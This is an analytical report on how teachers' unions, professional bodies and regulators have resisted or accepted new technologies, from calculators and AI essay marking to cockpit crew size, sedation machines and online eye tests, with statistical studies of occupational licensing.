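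So the council was mostly right, and the protesters had a point about younger children. But most of the studies lasted weeks or months, so they could not measure how ten years of calculator use affects a person's arithmetic. The council eventually moved towards its critics, issuing a new statement that emphasised a "balance" between calculators and work on paper, as Cavanagh (2005) reported in *NCTM Elaborates on Position on the Use of Calculators in Classrooms*.

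Calculators threatened hardly any teacher's job, and many teachers opposed them anyway, so resistance alone is poor evidence of a financial motive.

### Full-time online charter schools

Charter schools are publicly funded schools that operate outside the ordinary district system. Some teach entirely online, with pupils at home and a parent often supervising the work. An online school can replace the local teacher altogether, so teachers cannot stop it by ignoring it, as they could with a classroom television.

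American teachers' unions opposed online charter schools early. In 2001 the NEA adopted a policy that called for an absolute ban on charters for home-schooling, including online ones, partly because children would miss the social side of school. In Wisconsin the state teachers' union sued over an online academy. An appeals court ruled in 2007 that the school broke state law, in part because unlicensed parents were doing work that the law reserved for licensed teachers. The next year the legislature changed the law to let the schools continue, but capped their enrolment for a time.

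Later results support the unions' alarm. The *Online Charter School Study* (2015), by CREDO, a research centre at Stanford University, compared the progress of online charter pupils with that of pupils in ordinary public schools, matched on earlier test scores, poverty, ethnicity and other characteristics. The online pupils fell behind by 0.25 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.10 in reading. CREDO converts such gaps into days of learning in a 180-day school year, and it repeated the analysis with newer data in *As a Matter of Fact* (2023).

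| CREDO study | Pupils in | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Online charter schools | 180 fewer days | 72 fewer days |
| 2023 | Online charter schools | 124 fewer days | 58 fewer days |
| 2023 | All charter schools | 6 more days | 16 more days |

The conversion into days is rough, and a figure of 180 does not mean that pupils learned nothing all year. Matching can also miss things, since a child who leaves an ordinary school because of illness or bullying may have the same past scores as her match but much worse prospects. *Virtual Illusion* (Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2020) followed pupils in Indiana who moved into online charter schools and found large losses that persisted for years, which at least rules out a brief dip after changing schools. Charter school advocates also accepted the problem. In 2016 the National Alliance for Public Charter Schools and two allied organisations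 called for tougher regulation of online charters, against their own interest.

The unions deserve some credit for this, but less than the first two rows of the table might suggest. Their early objections were largely about socialisation, public money and licences, and less about test scores. Unions have also fought the expansion of charter schools in general, and the last row gives little support to a general warning about pupils' learning.

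### Machine marking in Australia

Australian pupils sit national literacy and numeracy tests known as NAPLAN, which include a writing task. In 2015 the national curriculum authority, ACARA, announced plans to have software mark the writing once the tests moved online. Engineers would train the software on the marking criteria and more than 1,000 pieces of pupils' writing until it could predict the scores human markers gave. ACARA expected faster results, so that teachers could act on them sooner.

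By September 2017 the plan was more cautious. *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans*, an iTnews article, reports that the software and a human would both mark each script at first, and a senior human marker would resolve any difference between their marks.

The New South Wales Teachers Federation, the union for public-school teachers in Australia's most populous state, commissioned a critique from Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Perelman was already a well-known opponent of essay-scoring software. He and a group of students had written a program that produced fluent nonsense, which commercial scoring systems gave high marks. In *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, Perelman (2017) objected that ACARA had tested its software only on persuasive essays, had neglected unfavourable research and had not checked whether pupils could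 trick it. He advised against machine marking, even alongside a human marker.

The federation called ACARA's work "methodologically flawed" and "massively incomplete". Teachers' groups also argued that a computer cannot value creativity and that computer marking would damage how pupils learn to write. Soon afterwards the press reported that New South Wales had ruled out the software. In December 2017 all state and federal education ministers agreed not to use it. They issued no communiqué at the time, and the public learned of the decision only in the new year.

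The *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program* (2018), a report on the software's performance, appeared that same January. The researchers used over 11,000 essays from a nationally representative sample, written in response to eight persuasive and four narrative prompts. They found that the software agreed with human markers as consistently as two independent sets of human markers agreed with each other, and that it resisted attempts to manipulate the marks.

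These results answer two of Perelman's main complaints, since they cover narrative writing and attempts to cheat, but they don't address the argument about teaching. Software trained to predict human scores may rely on features that usually accompany good writing, such as length and vocabulary. It can match human markers closely while pupils are writing for people, but may match them less closely if teachers start coaching pupils to write for the software. Only a trial in real schools over several years could have tested this, and the ministers' decision ruled one out.

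The union's influence is harder to judge. iTnews described the ministers as heeding teachers' groups, and ACARA said that they had acted to "allay" concerns even though its own research showed the software could be a viable option. The federation supplied an expert critique and a good deal of publicity, but it had no veto, and elected ministers made the decision. Some of them had other worries about moving the tests online, and Western Australia's minister had suggested that schools might get another year to switch.

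The NSW Teachers Federation also had wider aims. Its own account, *Robo-Marking offline…for now*, attacks the whole online version of NAPLAN. The federation's president argued that the results would be invalid if some pupils typed while others wrote by hand. He also urged teachers to stay "alert", because education businesses would not easily give up on machine marking.

In this case, teachers who distrusted the software could not quietly avoid using it, because a central authority marks the scripts. Anyone who wanted to stop its use had to do so publicly and for the whole country.

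### New Zealand's different answer

New Zealand has gone ahead with a similar system. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) has used software to help mark its national writing assessment since 2025. The assessment matters more to individual pupils than NAPLAN does, because they need to meet literacy standards to gain the main school qualification. People therefore check a substantial share of the results, especially those near the pass mark.

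NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* reports the results of an independent review that NZQA commissioned from the New Zealand Council for Educational Research. In the first assessment of 2026, the software's scores on individual elements of the marking guide matched the human scores exactly 79.6% of the time and were within one point 99.8% of the time. Its total scores were within one point of the human totals 84.5% of the time.

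The reviewers also used a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement and penalises large errors more heavily than small ones. It can be written as

κ = 1 − D/E

where D is the average squared difference between the machine's score and the human's for the same script, and E is what the average would be if someone paired the two sets of scores at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The total scores reached 0.872, so the squared disagreement was about 13% of what random pairing would produce.

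That is strong agreement, although 15.5% of total scores were more than one point away from the human mark. A two-point error could decide the result for a pupil close to the pass mark but not for one far above it, so it makes sense for human markers to focus on borderline pupils. The reviewers also concluded that the software treated pupils equitably across gender, ethnicity and socio-economic background.

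According to NZQA, schools had told it that faster results would help them prepare pupils for the next attempt, and in 2025 the marking software and other improvements brought results forward by 3.5 to 4.5 weeks. NZQA's own account of what schools wanted is weak evidence of what classroom teachers think about machine marking.

Comparing the two countries does not show what Australia gained or lost from its union's campaign, because New Zealand's software is about eight years newer, its human checks concentrate on borderline scripts, and its assessment has a different purpose. But New Zealand's safeguards broadly resemble those ACARA proposed in 2017, when it offered a human marker for every script at the start. New Zealand now has published error rates from live use, and Australia gave up the chance to collect its own when its ministers stopped the plan.

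### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea tried to move faster than either country. In 2023 the government of President Yoon Suk Yeol announced that AI textbooks would enter classrooms in March 2025, beginning with mathematics, English and computing in selected grades. The software would adjust the exercises to each pupil's answers. South Korean schools have to use an official textbook, and the state pays for it during compulsory schooling, so the plan would have given the software to every pupil in those grades.

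Teachers' organisations were divided. The left-leaning Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union opposed the programme. The larger and more conservative Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations was more accommodating, but it worried about preparation and pace, and wanted schools to have a choice. Many parents were also unhappy, mainly about screen time, and more than 50,000 people signed a petition in 2024 asking the government to hold off.

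In December 2024, weeks after Yoon's failed attempt to impose martial law, the opposition Democratic Party used its control of the National Assembly to pass a bill stripping the software of textbook status. The acting president vetoed the bill in January 2025. By then the education ministry had backed down and made the first year voluntary. About a third of schools signed up. The rate was around 98% in the conservative city of Daegu and around 8% in Sejong, where a progressive ran the education office. Teachers in the two cities had the same national unions, so the gap probably owes more to the local education offices than to the unions.

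The Democratic Party's candidate, Lee Jae-myung, won the presidential election in June 2025. On 4 August the National Assembly reclassified the software as supplementary material, which is optional for schools. The number of schools using it fell by about half in the second semester.

Problems with cost and quality had weakened the programme before that vote. Schools paid for the software by annual subscription, and local education offices objected to the recurring expense. Publishers had worked to a tight schedule, and teachers and pupils complained of login trouble and errors in the content. These problems strengthened the union's arguments, but they would have counted against the product even without a union. The change of government looks like the decisive cause, because the same assembly had passed almost the same measure eight months earlier, with the same union in favour, and a veto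 had stopped it.

During the months when use of the textbooks was voluntary, schools returned to the older kind of gatekeeping. Most refused the textbooks, much as teachers in American Samoa gradually moved away from televised lessons after 1973.

### The five tests in Australia and South Korea

Both cases are famous because there was a public fight. Historians rarely write about a technology that teachers accepted without fuss, and there is no record of one that a ministry dropped in private for fear of the unions. The cases can therefore show how gatekeepers behave in a conflict, but not how often conflict occurs or how often the gatekeepers are right. The five tests can still help to judge the motives in these two disputes.

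The objections matched the risks more closely than they matched teachers' financial interests. Some Australian teachers earn extra money by marking NAPLAN scripts, but this work is temporary and matters little to a union of salaried teachers. In South Korea the government presented the textbooks as help for teachers and did not propose to cut teaching posts. Teachers in both countries did have interests besides income to protect, since they wanted to keep control over their lessons and, in South Korea, their time. A teacher's control of a lesson may well be good for pupils.

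The Australian critics handled evidence better than the union that hired them. Perelman listed specific gaps, some of which researchers could fill. After winning, the federation warned members that the idea might return, but it had not said what result would change its mind. The ministers came closer to the standard when they said that further research would inform any new decision. In South Korea, some people asked for a trial before national adoption. The government could have provided one, and the ministry's hurry strengthened their case.

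Neither side in Australia could point to perfect human marking. If two sets of human markers differ from each other as much as the software differs from them, inconsistency is as good a reason to reject the humans as the software. The objection about creativity holds only if human markers, working quickly through large piles of scripts with a fixed marking guide, reward creativity more than the software does. Researchers could study whether they do. In South Korea, critics complained that nobody had shown the AI textbooks to improve learning. Schools do not require that proof for paper textbooks, but a higher standard was defensible for the AI textbooks because they cost more and collected data about children.

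The cases differ most clearly in whether opponents would accept AI under certain conditions. ACARA offered a human marker for every script and a senior marker for disagreements, but the federation's expert rejected even that. This was the weakest part of the Australian opposition, because double marking would have put few pupils at risk and produced the missing evidence. In South Korea, the more conservative teachers' federation was willing to accept the textbooks if they were introduced more slowly and schools could choose whether to use them. The final law also made the textbooks voluntary rather than banning them.

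Neither dispute offers a clear example for the last test, because no teachers' organisation owned a rival marking system or textbook. The federation said that it supported the appropriate use of online learning, but saying so did not commit it to anything. How a union treats AI that it helps to run would be better evidence, and the American Federation of Teachers has since made an agreement with AI companies to train its members.

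## Historical cases from other workplaces

Few teachers stood to lose their jobs to a calculator or a marking program. Newspaper printers, dockworkers and flight engineers faced machines that could end their occupations, and anaesthetists and optometrists faced the loss of regular fees. These groups had more money at stake than teachers did, and some specified the compensation they wanted in return for giving way.

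### Printers and dockworkers who sold their consent

Printers at New York's newspapers set type on Linotype machines, which cast each line in hot metal, and computers threatened to make that skill worthless. Their union, Typographical Union No. 6, or "Big Six", was worried about its members' jobs and could stop the papers from appearing. In negotiations that followed a 114-day strike in 1962–63, the publishers bargained away their right to introduce new kinds of automation, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, the union asked for half of the wage savings. The owner, Dorothy Schiff, got rid of the computer instead, according to TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers*.

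The publishers finally won the right to automate in July 1974. In return they guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the New York Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The printers approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 to 41, TIME's *New York Goes Modern* reported that week.

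When the printers' union struck the Daily News in May 1974, the paper could print two million copies a day without any printers, according to History of Information. The strike showed the union how weak it was, yet publishers then promised it a great deal. One likely reason is that the Times was less prepared than the News. The Times printed its last Linotype edition in July 1978, four years after the deal, so it probably still needed its printers in 1974.

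In *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, the historian Joshua Freeman compares the printers with four other groups of New York workers, including dockworkers. He concludes that their unions had some success in protecting members' jobs but less in preserving blue-collar work for the next generation. The printers' 1974 vote did not include people who would have entered the trade later.

West Coast dockworkers had made a similar bargain in 1960. Their contracts and customs limited how much cargo a crane could lift in one sling and set the number of men in a gang. The new agreement removed these limits and let employers "utilize labor-saving devices", in the words of ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960), as long as they followed the contract's safety rules. In exchange, employers paid into what the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization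 and Modernization* (1960) calls a Modernization and Improvement Fund.

According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, the union's leaders had concluded that they couldn't hold off the machines forever. It estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, and says the dockworkers of the time got higher wages, job security and better pensions.

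Support for the bargain shrank as the machines arrived. Members ratified the first agreement by two to one and the second, in 1966, by only seven to five, according to Workers' Liberty, a socialist group hostile to the union's leaders. A 134-day strike followed in 1971–72. Still, full-time registered dockworkers on the West Coast earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet 7* (2025). The association represents employers, who have a reason to advertise high pay, and the average leaves out the people the ports no longer needed to hire.

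The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts, had said that it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive. It struck for three days in October 2024 and then declared an impasse over semi-automated cranes. Employers argued that American ports were falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. President-elect Donald Trump sided with the union, writing that the money saved by automation was "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm" to workers, as quoted in Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract*.

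The settlement raised top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years. A person familiar with the talks told Fortune (2025) that it also gave ports more freedom to introduce technology, but requires them to hire new workers when they do. The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction" (Supply Chain Dive, 2025). The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) reported that nearly 99% of votes were in favour.

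The East Coast terms leave employers and the union less to share. Suppose a crane costs $400,000 a year and does the work of people who together earn $1 million a year. If the employer can let those jobs lapse as people retire, the crane eventually saves $600,000 a year, and the union can bargain for part of it. If the employer has to keep the same number of workers, the crane adds $400,000 a year to its costs and is worth buying only if it moves enough extra cargo to cover that amount. The rule protects future dockworkers, whom the 1960 agreement left out, but only until the contract expires in September 2030.

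All these unions said openly that they were defending jobs. Nobody had to find out whether computer typesetting was dangerous, so the two sides could settle the matter with money.

### The third crew member

Safety concerns were much harder to separate from job protection in the cockpit. In 1948 US regulators required airliners above 80,000 pounds to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Pilots and flight engineers then fought over the third seat, and in 1961 federal mediators awarded it to the pilots at one airline. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight rule in 1965 and began to judge each aircraft by its crew's workload. It soon certified the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 for crews of two.

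Pilots' unions used their contracts to keep a third crew member in the cockpit. United Airlines took delivery of its first 737 in 1968 and had to fly its 737s with three crew members until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. At other airlines, arbitrators decided case by case. In 1971 one allowed two-person crews at Aloha Airlines because it flew in good weather and light traffic, and in 1973 another required three at Wien, where conditions were harder.

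The dispute became national in 1980, when the FAA certified a new jet, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest US pilots' union, objected. In March 1981, after an agreement with the union averted a walkout, President Reagan appointed a task force (The Christian Science Monitor, *For the record (4)*). Its three members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general. They had 120 days, held ten days of public hearings, and borrowed experts from NASA and the Air Force who had no stake in the result.

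ALPA argued that two pilots could become overloaded or one could fall ill, that automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed, and that crowded skies required a third person to help watch for other aircraft. The union conceded that a third crew member might become unnecessary if conditions improved.

In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) unanimously rejected the claim that safety required a third person in the cockpit. They had examined 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Official investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

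| Accident rate, 1971–80 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from injuries in turbulence on the Boeing 747, which had a crew of three. The last row favours the union, but the task force gave more weight to departures. Most accidents happen near airports, and the two-person jets flew shorter trips, so they took off and landed more often per hour of flying.

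The task force also found that Boeing's data did not support the company's claim that two-person crews were safer. When it reapplied the FAA's rules for excluding irrelevant accidents, it excluded 50 more, and the apparent advantage of two-person crews disappeared.

Some evidence supported ALPA's case for three-person crews. In a voluntary reporting system run by NASA, two-person crews probably reported straying from their assigned altitude at a higher rate than three-person crews. In 37% of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported noticing in time to avoid, the third person saw the other aircraft first. The task force discounted these reports because nobody had verified them and analysts often had to infer the size of the crew.

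McLucas and colleagues went a little beyond their data when they concluded that two-person crews were "at least as safe" as three-person crews. The rates in the table imply only about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, a rough 95% confidence interval for the two-person rate per departure runs from about half the three-person rate to about 40% above it. The data provided no evidence that a third crew member improved safety, but they could not rule out a modest benefit.

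Accidents became rarer after two-pilot crews became standard. According to FlightGlobal's report on Boeing's annual review, the accident rate fell by 45% in 20 years and fatal accidents fell by nearly 80%. Aircraft and training also improved, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of crew size, but they make it unlikely that removing the flight engineer did great harm. ALPA now defends the two-person crew, which it describes in *Aviation's Safeguard* as "rigorously tested and proven to be safe".

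### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have since proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long-haul flights could carry fewer pilots. Pilots' unions oppose this too. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that nobody could currently show that the arrangement would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit.

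They drew on interviews, a survey, earlier research and two simulator experiments, in which the solo periods were designed to last up to 150 minutes. Several problems had no good solution:

- A second pilot notices that a colleague is incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average, according to one simulation study. Existing sensors are less accurate, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
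- People think poorly just after waking, for up to 35 minutes. The experimental procedure kept the waking pilot out of decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants found it hard to follow in an emergency.
- A pilot flying alone has nobody to check decisions. One participant chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back.
- Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits to the toilet, which is less than 150 minutes.

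The research did not establish that flying with fewer pilots at the controls would be dangerous. The researchers could not assess the cockpit systems that manufacturers were planning, because the manufacturers did not give them details. In one small experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just woken up. EASA concluded that cockpits would have to change first, and that airlines should gain experience with the new systems while two pilots are still flying.

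The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, went further and called the risks "beyond tolerable levels". The unions clearly have an interest in jobs too. *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign by the transport workers' federation ITF, describes smaller crews as "the leading edge of automation-driven de-staffing across aviation". *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) reports that nearly 77% of the airline pilots in a European Cockpit Association survey said they had briefly fallen asleep in the cockpit within the previous four weeks. The association represents pilots, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. If the figure is even roughly right, having a second person awake matters a good deal. Manufacturers could reply that solo periods would give pilots more chances to sleep properly, but Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether pilots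 would end up less tired.

The unions had mixed motives in both disputes, so motive cannot explain why they lost in 1981 and won, for now, in 2025. The disputes differed in the evidence available and the standard of proof. By 1981, two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures in the United States, whereas the researchers in 2025 had no airline record of long solo periods to examine. Reagan's task force looked for signs that two-person crews were worse, while EASA asked whether anyone could show that a lone pilot was as safe. If the task force had required that kind of proof for each new cockpit, its evidence from 23 accidents might not have been enough.

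### The Sedasys sedation machine

Sedasys, a machine made by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, gave patients the sedative propofol during routine bowel or stomach examinations. Propofol's label called for an anaesthesia specialist, and the machine was meant to let the examining team work without one.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) opposed Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted anesthesia device. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, the society told the FDA that there was too little safety data, that the machine was limited in how it measured oxygen and carbon dioxide, and that it could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness. A study or a redesign could address these specific faults, but anaesthetists could also lose a fee for each patient the machine sedated.

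The society could not block the machine, but the FDA could. An advisory panel backed approval in May 2009 on condition that a three-person team was present, but the agency refused in 2010, as the Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System* records. It wanted a trial comparing the machine with anaesthetists, and the company complained that nobody had mentioned this before, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*. The right comparison is with whoever would otherwise sedate the patient. The FDA's request was reasonable if that was an anaesthetist, but if it was a nurse using a milder drug, the trial would have held the machine to a higher standard than the care the patient would otherwise have received.

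The company appealed, then withdrew the appeal shortly before a hearing in December 2011 (FDA, 2011). The FDA approved the machine in May 2013, but only for light to moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults. The anaesthetists had failed to keep the machine off the market, but the FDA used the ASA's own scales of sedation and patient health to define those limits (FDA, 2013).

Sales of the Sedasys anesthesia system began in October 2014, and only a handful of facilities ever used it, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. In May 2015 the manufacturer began a recall in the FDA's most serious class, which is listed in ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the system in March 2016.

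Many accounts blame anaesthetists for the failure of Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's automated sedation system. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* mentions "tremendous pushback" from them, but also poor sales and a wider restructuring of the company's device business. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, a federal study of failed innovations, gives lack of demand as the main cause, under which it lists both the society's opposition and the small number of procedures the machine could be used for.

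The narrow approval may have been enough to make Sedasys fail commercially. A hospital that still needs anaesthetists for sicker patients and deeper sedation saves little by replacing them for the easiest cases. Professional opposition probably made buyers more cautious, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of the machine's limited uses and a serious recall. The safety question also remained unsettled. A study of how staff responded to the machine's alarms ended early with 51 patients, according to Ethicon's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*.

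### Online eye tests

Opternative, a company later called Visibly, offered an at-home eye test. The customer stood ten feet from a computer screen and answered questions about what was on it. For $35, a licensed eye doctor in the customer's state would review the results and decide whether to write a prescription for glasses or contact lenses. The test was open only to people aged 18 to 55 who had already had a prescription, and the website warned that the test did not check eye health.

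South Carolina stopped the service in 2016 with a law that forbids eye doctors to prescribe lenses based solely on an automated test. The state's optometrists' association had lobbied for the bill. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed it, writing that it used health rules "to stifle competition for the benefit of a single industry". Legislators overrode the veto 98 to 1 in the House and 39 to 3 in the Senate.

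The optometrists argued that an in-person examination can find glaucoma, diabetes and other diseases that a patient has not noticed, as well as damage from badly fitting contact lenses. The American Optometric Association's *Patient Victory in South Carolina Decision To Dismiss Baseless Opternative Lawsuit* notes that the state's medical association also supported the law. Opternative's lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2022), a libertarian law firm, replied that the law existed to protect optometrists' profits.

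Opternative lost its case nearly ten years after it sued. In *Opternative, Inc. v. South Carolina Board of Medical Examiners*, decided in January 2026, the South Carolina Supreme Court applied a very lenient standard, under which a challenger must disprove every conceivable justification for a law. Two experts had described the benefits of in-person examinations. The court acknowledged that their statements also partly supported the opposite conclusion, and that the American Academy of Ophthalmology does not consider such an examination necessary every time, but neither point mattered under its standard. The justices added that they expected legislators to keep the policy under review as AI develops.

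The ruling therefore gives little guidance on whether the test was safe. Opternative operates in 35 states, so researchers could in principle compare rates of missed eye disease there and in South Carolina, but the court did not rely on such a comparison.

The law does badly on two of the five tests. The state could have set a milder condition, such as letting people renew a prescription online if a doctor had examined their eyes recently. The law also lets optometrists use the same software in examinations at their own offices. The worry about undetected disease is still real. Many people probably visit an eye doctor only because they need new glasses, and if they can get glasses without the visit, some will never be checked for disease.

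### Mail-order dental aligners

SmileDirectClub sold clear plastic teeth aligners by post for less than orthodontists charged. Orthodontists fought the company, and it spent years in legal disputes. Dental boards had reason to be careful, because the US Supreme Court had ruled in 2015 that North Carolina's dentist-run board could face antitrust claims for driving out non-dentists who offered teeth whitening.

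The company filed for bankruptcy in September 2023 with nearly $900 million in debt and closed in December. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quotes an explanation that combines heavy losses, legal battles and resistance from orthodontists. As with Sedasys, it is hard to say how much that resistance contributed.

SmileDirectClub cancelled orders that it had not shipped and ended its "Lifetime Smile Guarantee", but it told customers on payment plans to keep paying, according to Fortune (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that some customers were halfway through treatment, could not easily get their own X-rays and scans, and worried that no orthodontist would take over. The American Dental Association advised its members on how to help these patients, in the ADA News article *ADA dentists can help patients abandoned by SmileDirectClub*.

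The closure harmed customers because the company ran out of money, so it doesn't prove the orthodontists right about whether aligners sent by post damage teeth. A local orthodontist can go bankrupt too, though with far fewer patients. A rule requiring sellers to set aside money to finish treatment and to hand over patients' records would have dealt with the problem directly and kept the cheaper product on sale. The customers who did get refunds got them because of New York's attorney general, who accused the company of illegally charging customers after it closed (Fortune, 2024).

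### What separates the cases

An outside body weighed the safety evidence in both cockpit disputes, and it had enough expertise to question the manufacturers as well as the unions. The FDA did the same for Sedasys, although it overruled its own advisers and took years. For the online eye test, legislators heard from the optometrists' lobby, the courts then asked only whether the legislators could have had a good reason, and no one at any stage had to decide whether the test harmed people.

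Payment settled the disputes in which one employer, or a group of them, collected the savings and could bargain with a single union. Such a deal would be much harder to arrange for eye tests, because thousands of scattered customers cannot organize to compensate optometrists. Some eye doctors earned money by reviewing Opternative's results, but the others could only lose business. A profession that expects to gain nothing from a new technology has more reason to ask for a ban. Compensation also protects only people who already have the job. It would have been the wrong way to settle the cockpit disputes, because paying off flight engineers would not protect passengers if the plane needed one to fly safely.

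The gatekeepers' power also depended on whether buyers could go elsewhere. Airlines cannot legally avoid the rules on crew size, so a mistake by the FAA or EASA would affect every passenger, which gave both regulators good reason to be thorough. Big Six lost its power once a newspaper could print without its members. When one state shut Opternative out, the company kept operating in others. SmileDirectClub mailed its aligners directly to customers, so orthodontists could raise its costs but could not stop people from ordering. Those customers paid less than an orthodontist would have charged, but when the company closed, many had no dentist who knew their case.

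## Statistical studies of licensing, unions and new technology

Well-known disputes like those over flight engineers, sedation machines and eye tests do not show how gatekeepers usually behave. Economists have tried to measure the typical effect of licences and unions by comparing many occupations or workplaces at once. They mostly measure wages, prices and patents, which are easier to measure than prevented injuries.

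### Finding a fair comparison

Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, used surveys from 44 countries and found that licensed workers earn 6 to 19% more than comparable unlicensed workers. The licence may not be the cause, because people who finish a long course and pass an examination might have earned more anyway. Nobody can observe what they would have earned without a licence, so researchers have to estimate it indirectly.

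Some studies compare pay in occupations that one state licenses and another does not. Suppose electricians earn $30 an hour in a state that licenses them and $25 in a state that doesn't, while painters, whom neither state licenses, earn $22 and $20. The licensing state seems to pay $2 more in general, which leaves $3 for the effect of the licence. The calculation assumes that without the law, electricians and painters would have had the same pay gap between the two states. The estimate is wrong if the state licensed electricians because of something else that affected their pay, such as a building boom.

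A researcher who knows when each law took effect can also track an occupation before and after the law, using states without it as the comparison. This assumes that the occupation would have followed parallel trends in the two groups of states if the law had not been passed. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years, but not whether they would have stayed parallel.

Researchers can estimate the effect of unionization by comparing firms where a union narrowly won an election with firms where it narrowly lost, a method called regression discontinuity design. A firm where the union won 51% of the vote probably resembles one where it won 49%, and luck may have decided both results. The comparison is valid only if neither side can control the result precisely and nothing else changes at the 50% line. Even then, the estimate applies only to close elections. The same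 method works for laws that apply above a certain number of employees, unless firms limit hiring to stay below the threshold.

### Why states pass licensing laws

States don't choose at random which occupations to license, so their reasons affect all the comparisons above. Carollo and colleagues tested their model of those choices on a database of laws covering more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. Over the second half of that period, the share of workers in licensed occupations rose from about 6% to more than 20%.

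To measure risk, the researchers used a survey in which workers rated matters such as the consequences of a mistake. They trained a statistical model to predict these ratings from written descriptions of each job's tasks, which let them score jobs in the government's 1939 and 1977 dictionaries of occupations. Using task descriptions also reduced the bias that could arise if workers rated their jobs as risky because the jobs required a licence.

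In 2020, a state was about seven percentage points more likely to regulate an occupation whose work was one standard deviation more critical. Complexity had a similar effect. States also tended to regulate riskier occupations earlier. But every state licenses barbers and cosmetologists, whose work scores below average for both risk and complexity.

Some of the evidence of self-interest comes from immigration before 1940. European immigrants tended to settle near people from their own country and work in the same trades. Carollo and colleagues used these patterns to predict how many immigrants from a national wave would enter each occupation in each state. The prediction leaves out immigrants who came because a local trade was booming, since the boom could have affected regulation in other ways.

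One more predicted immigrant per native worker over five years raised the probability of regulation by about 11 percentage points. That would be an enormous inflow. If the effect is proportional, one newcomer for every ten natives would raise the probability by about one point. When the researchers counted arrivals over ten years, the estimate fell from 11 points to about two. Legislators may have sincerely believed that newcomers were less competent, but many of the laws required citizenship, which has little to do with whether someone can audit a company's accounts.

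State professional associations had a larger effect. Carollo and colleagues dated the founding of 411 of them in nine occupations. Within five years of an association's founding, its occupation was about 20 percentage points more likely to be regulated in that state. The probability had not been rising beforehand, which supports the view that organising helped to cause the laws. However, some associations existed largely to obtain a law. Maryland's nurses wrote in 1906 that state registration had been the main early work of all the nursing associations, so the estimate probably reflects members' demand for a law as well as the association's skill in getting one.

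Civil engineers are an exception. Their national society at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat bills in several states, and the founding of state associations had no visible effect on when states regulated the profession. An association's power to get laws passed therefore depends on what its members want. The average across the nine occupations does not show whether members wanted safety or less competition, but the results as a whole support both motives.

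States have also rarely repealed licensing laws, and they eventually replaced more than half of their milder rules, such as certification, with licences. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Carollo and colleagues point out that technology and tasks change in the meantime, so the original case for a licence may have weakened. A scope of practice that a legislature wrote for human practitioners can therefore end up governing software.

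### Pay, prices and jobs

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) studied occupations that some states license and others don't. It found that licensing raised wages and working hours but reduced employment.

The fall in employment is more informative than the rise in wages, because wages rise whether a licence improves the quality of a service, which increases demand, or only keeps people out, which makes the service scarce. But better quality tends to increase the number of jobs, while restricting entry reduces it. In an earlier paper, *Occupational Licensing, Human Capital, and Labor Supply* (2018), Kleiner and Soltas proved that in their model the change in employment is enough to tell whether licensing makes people better or worse off overall.

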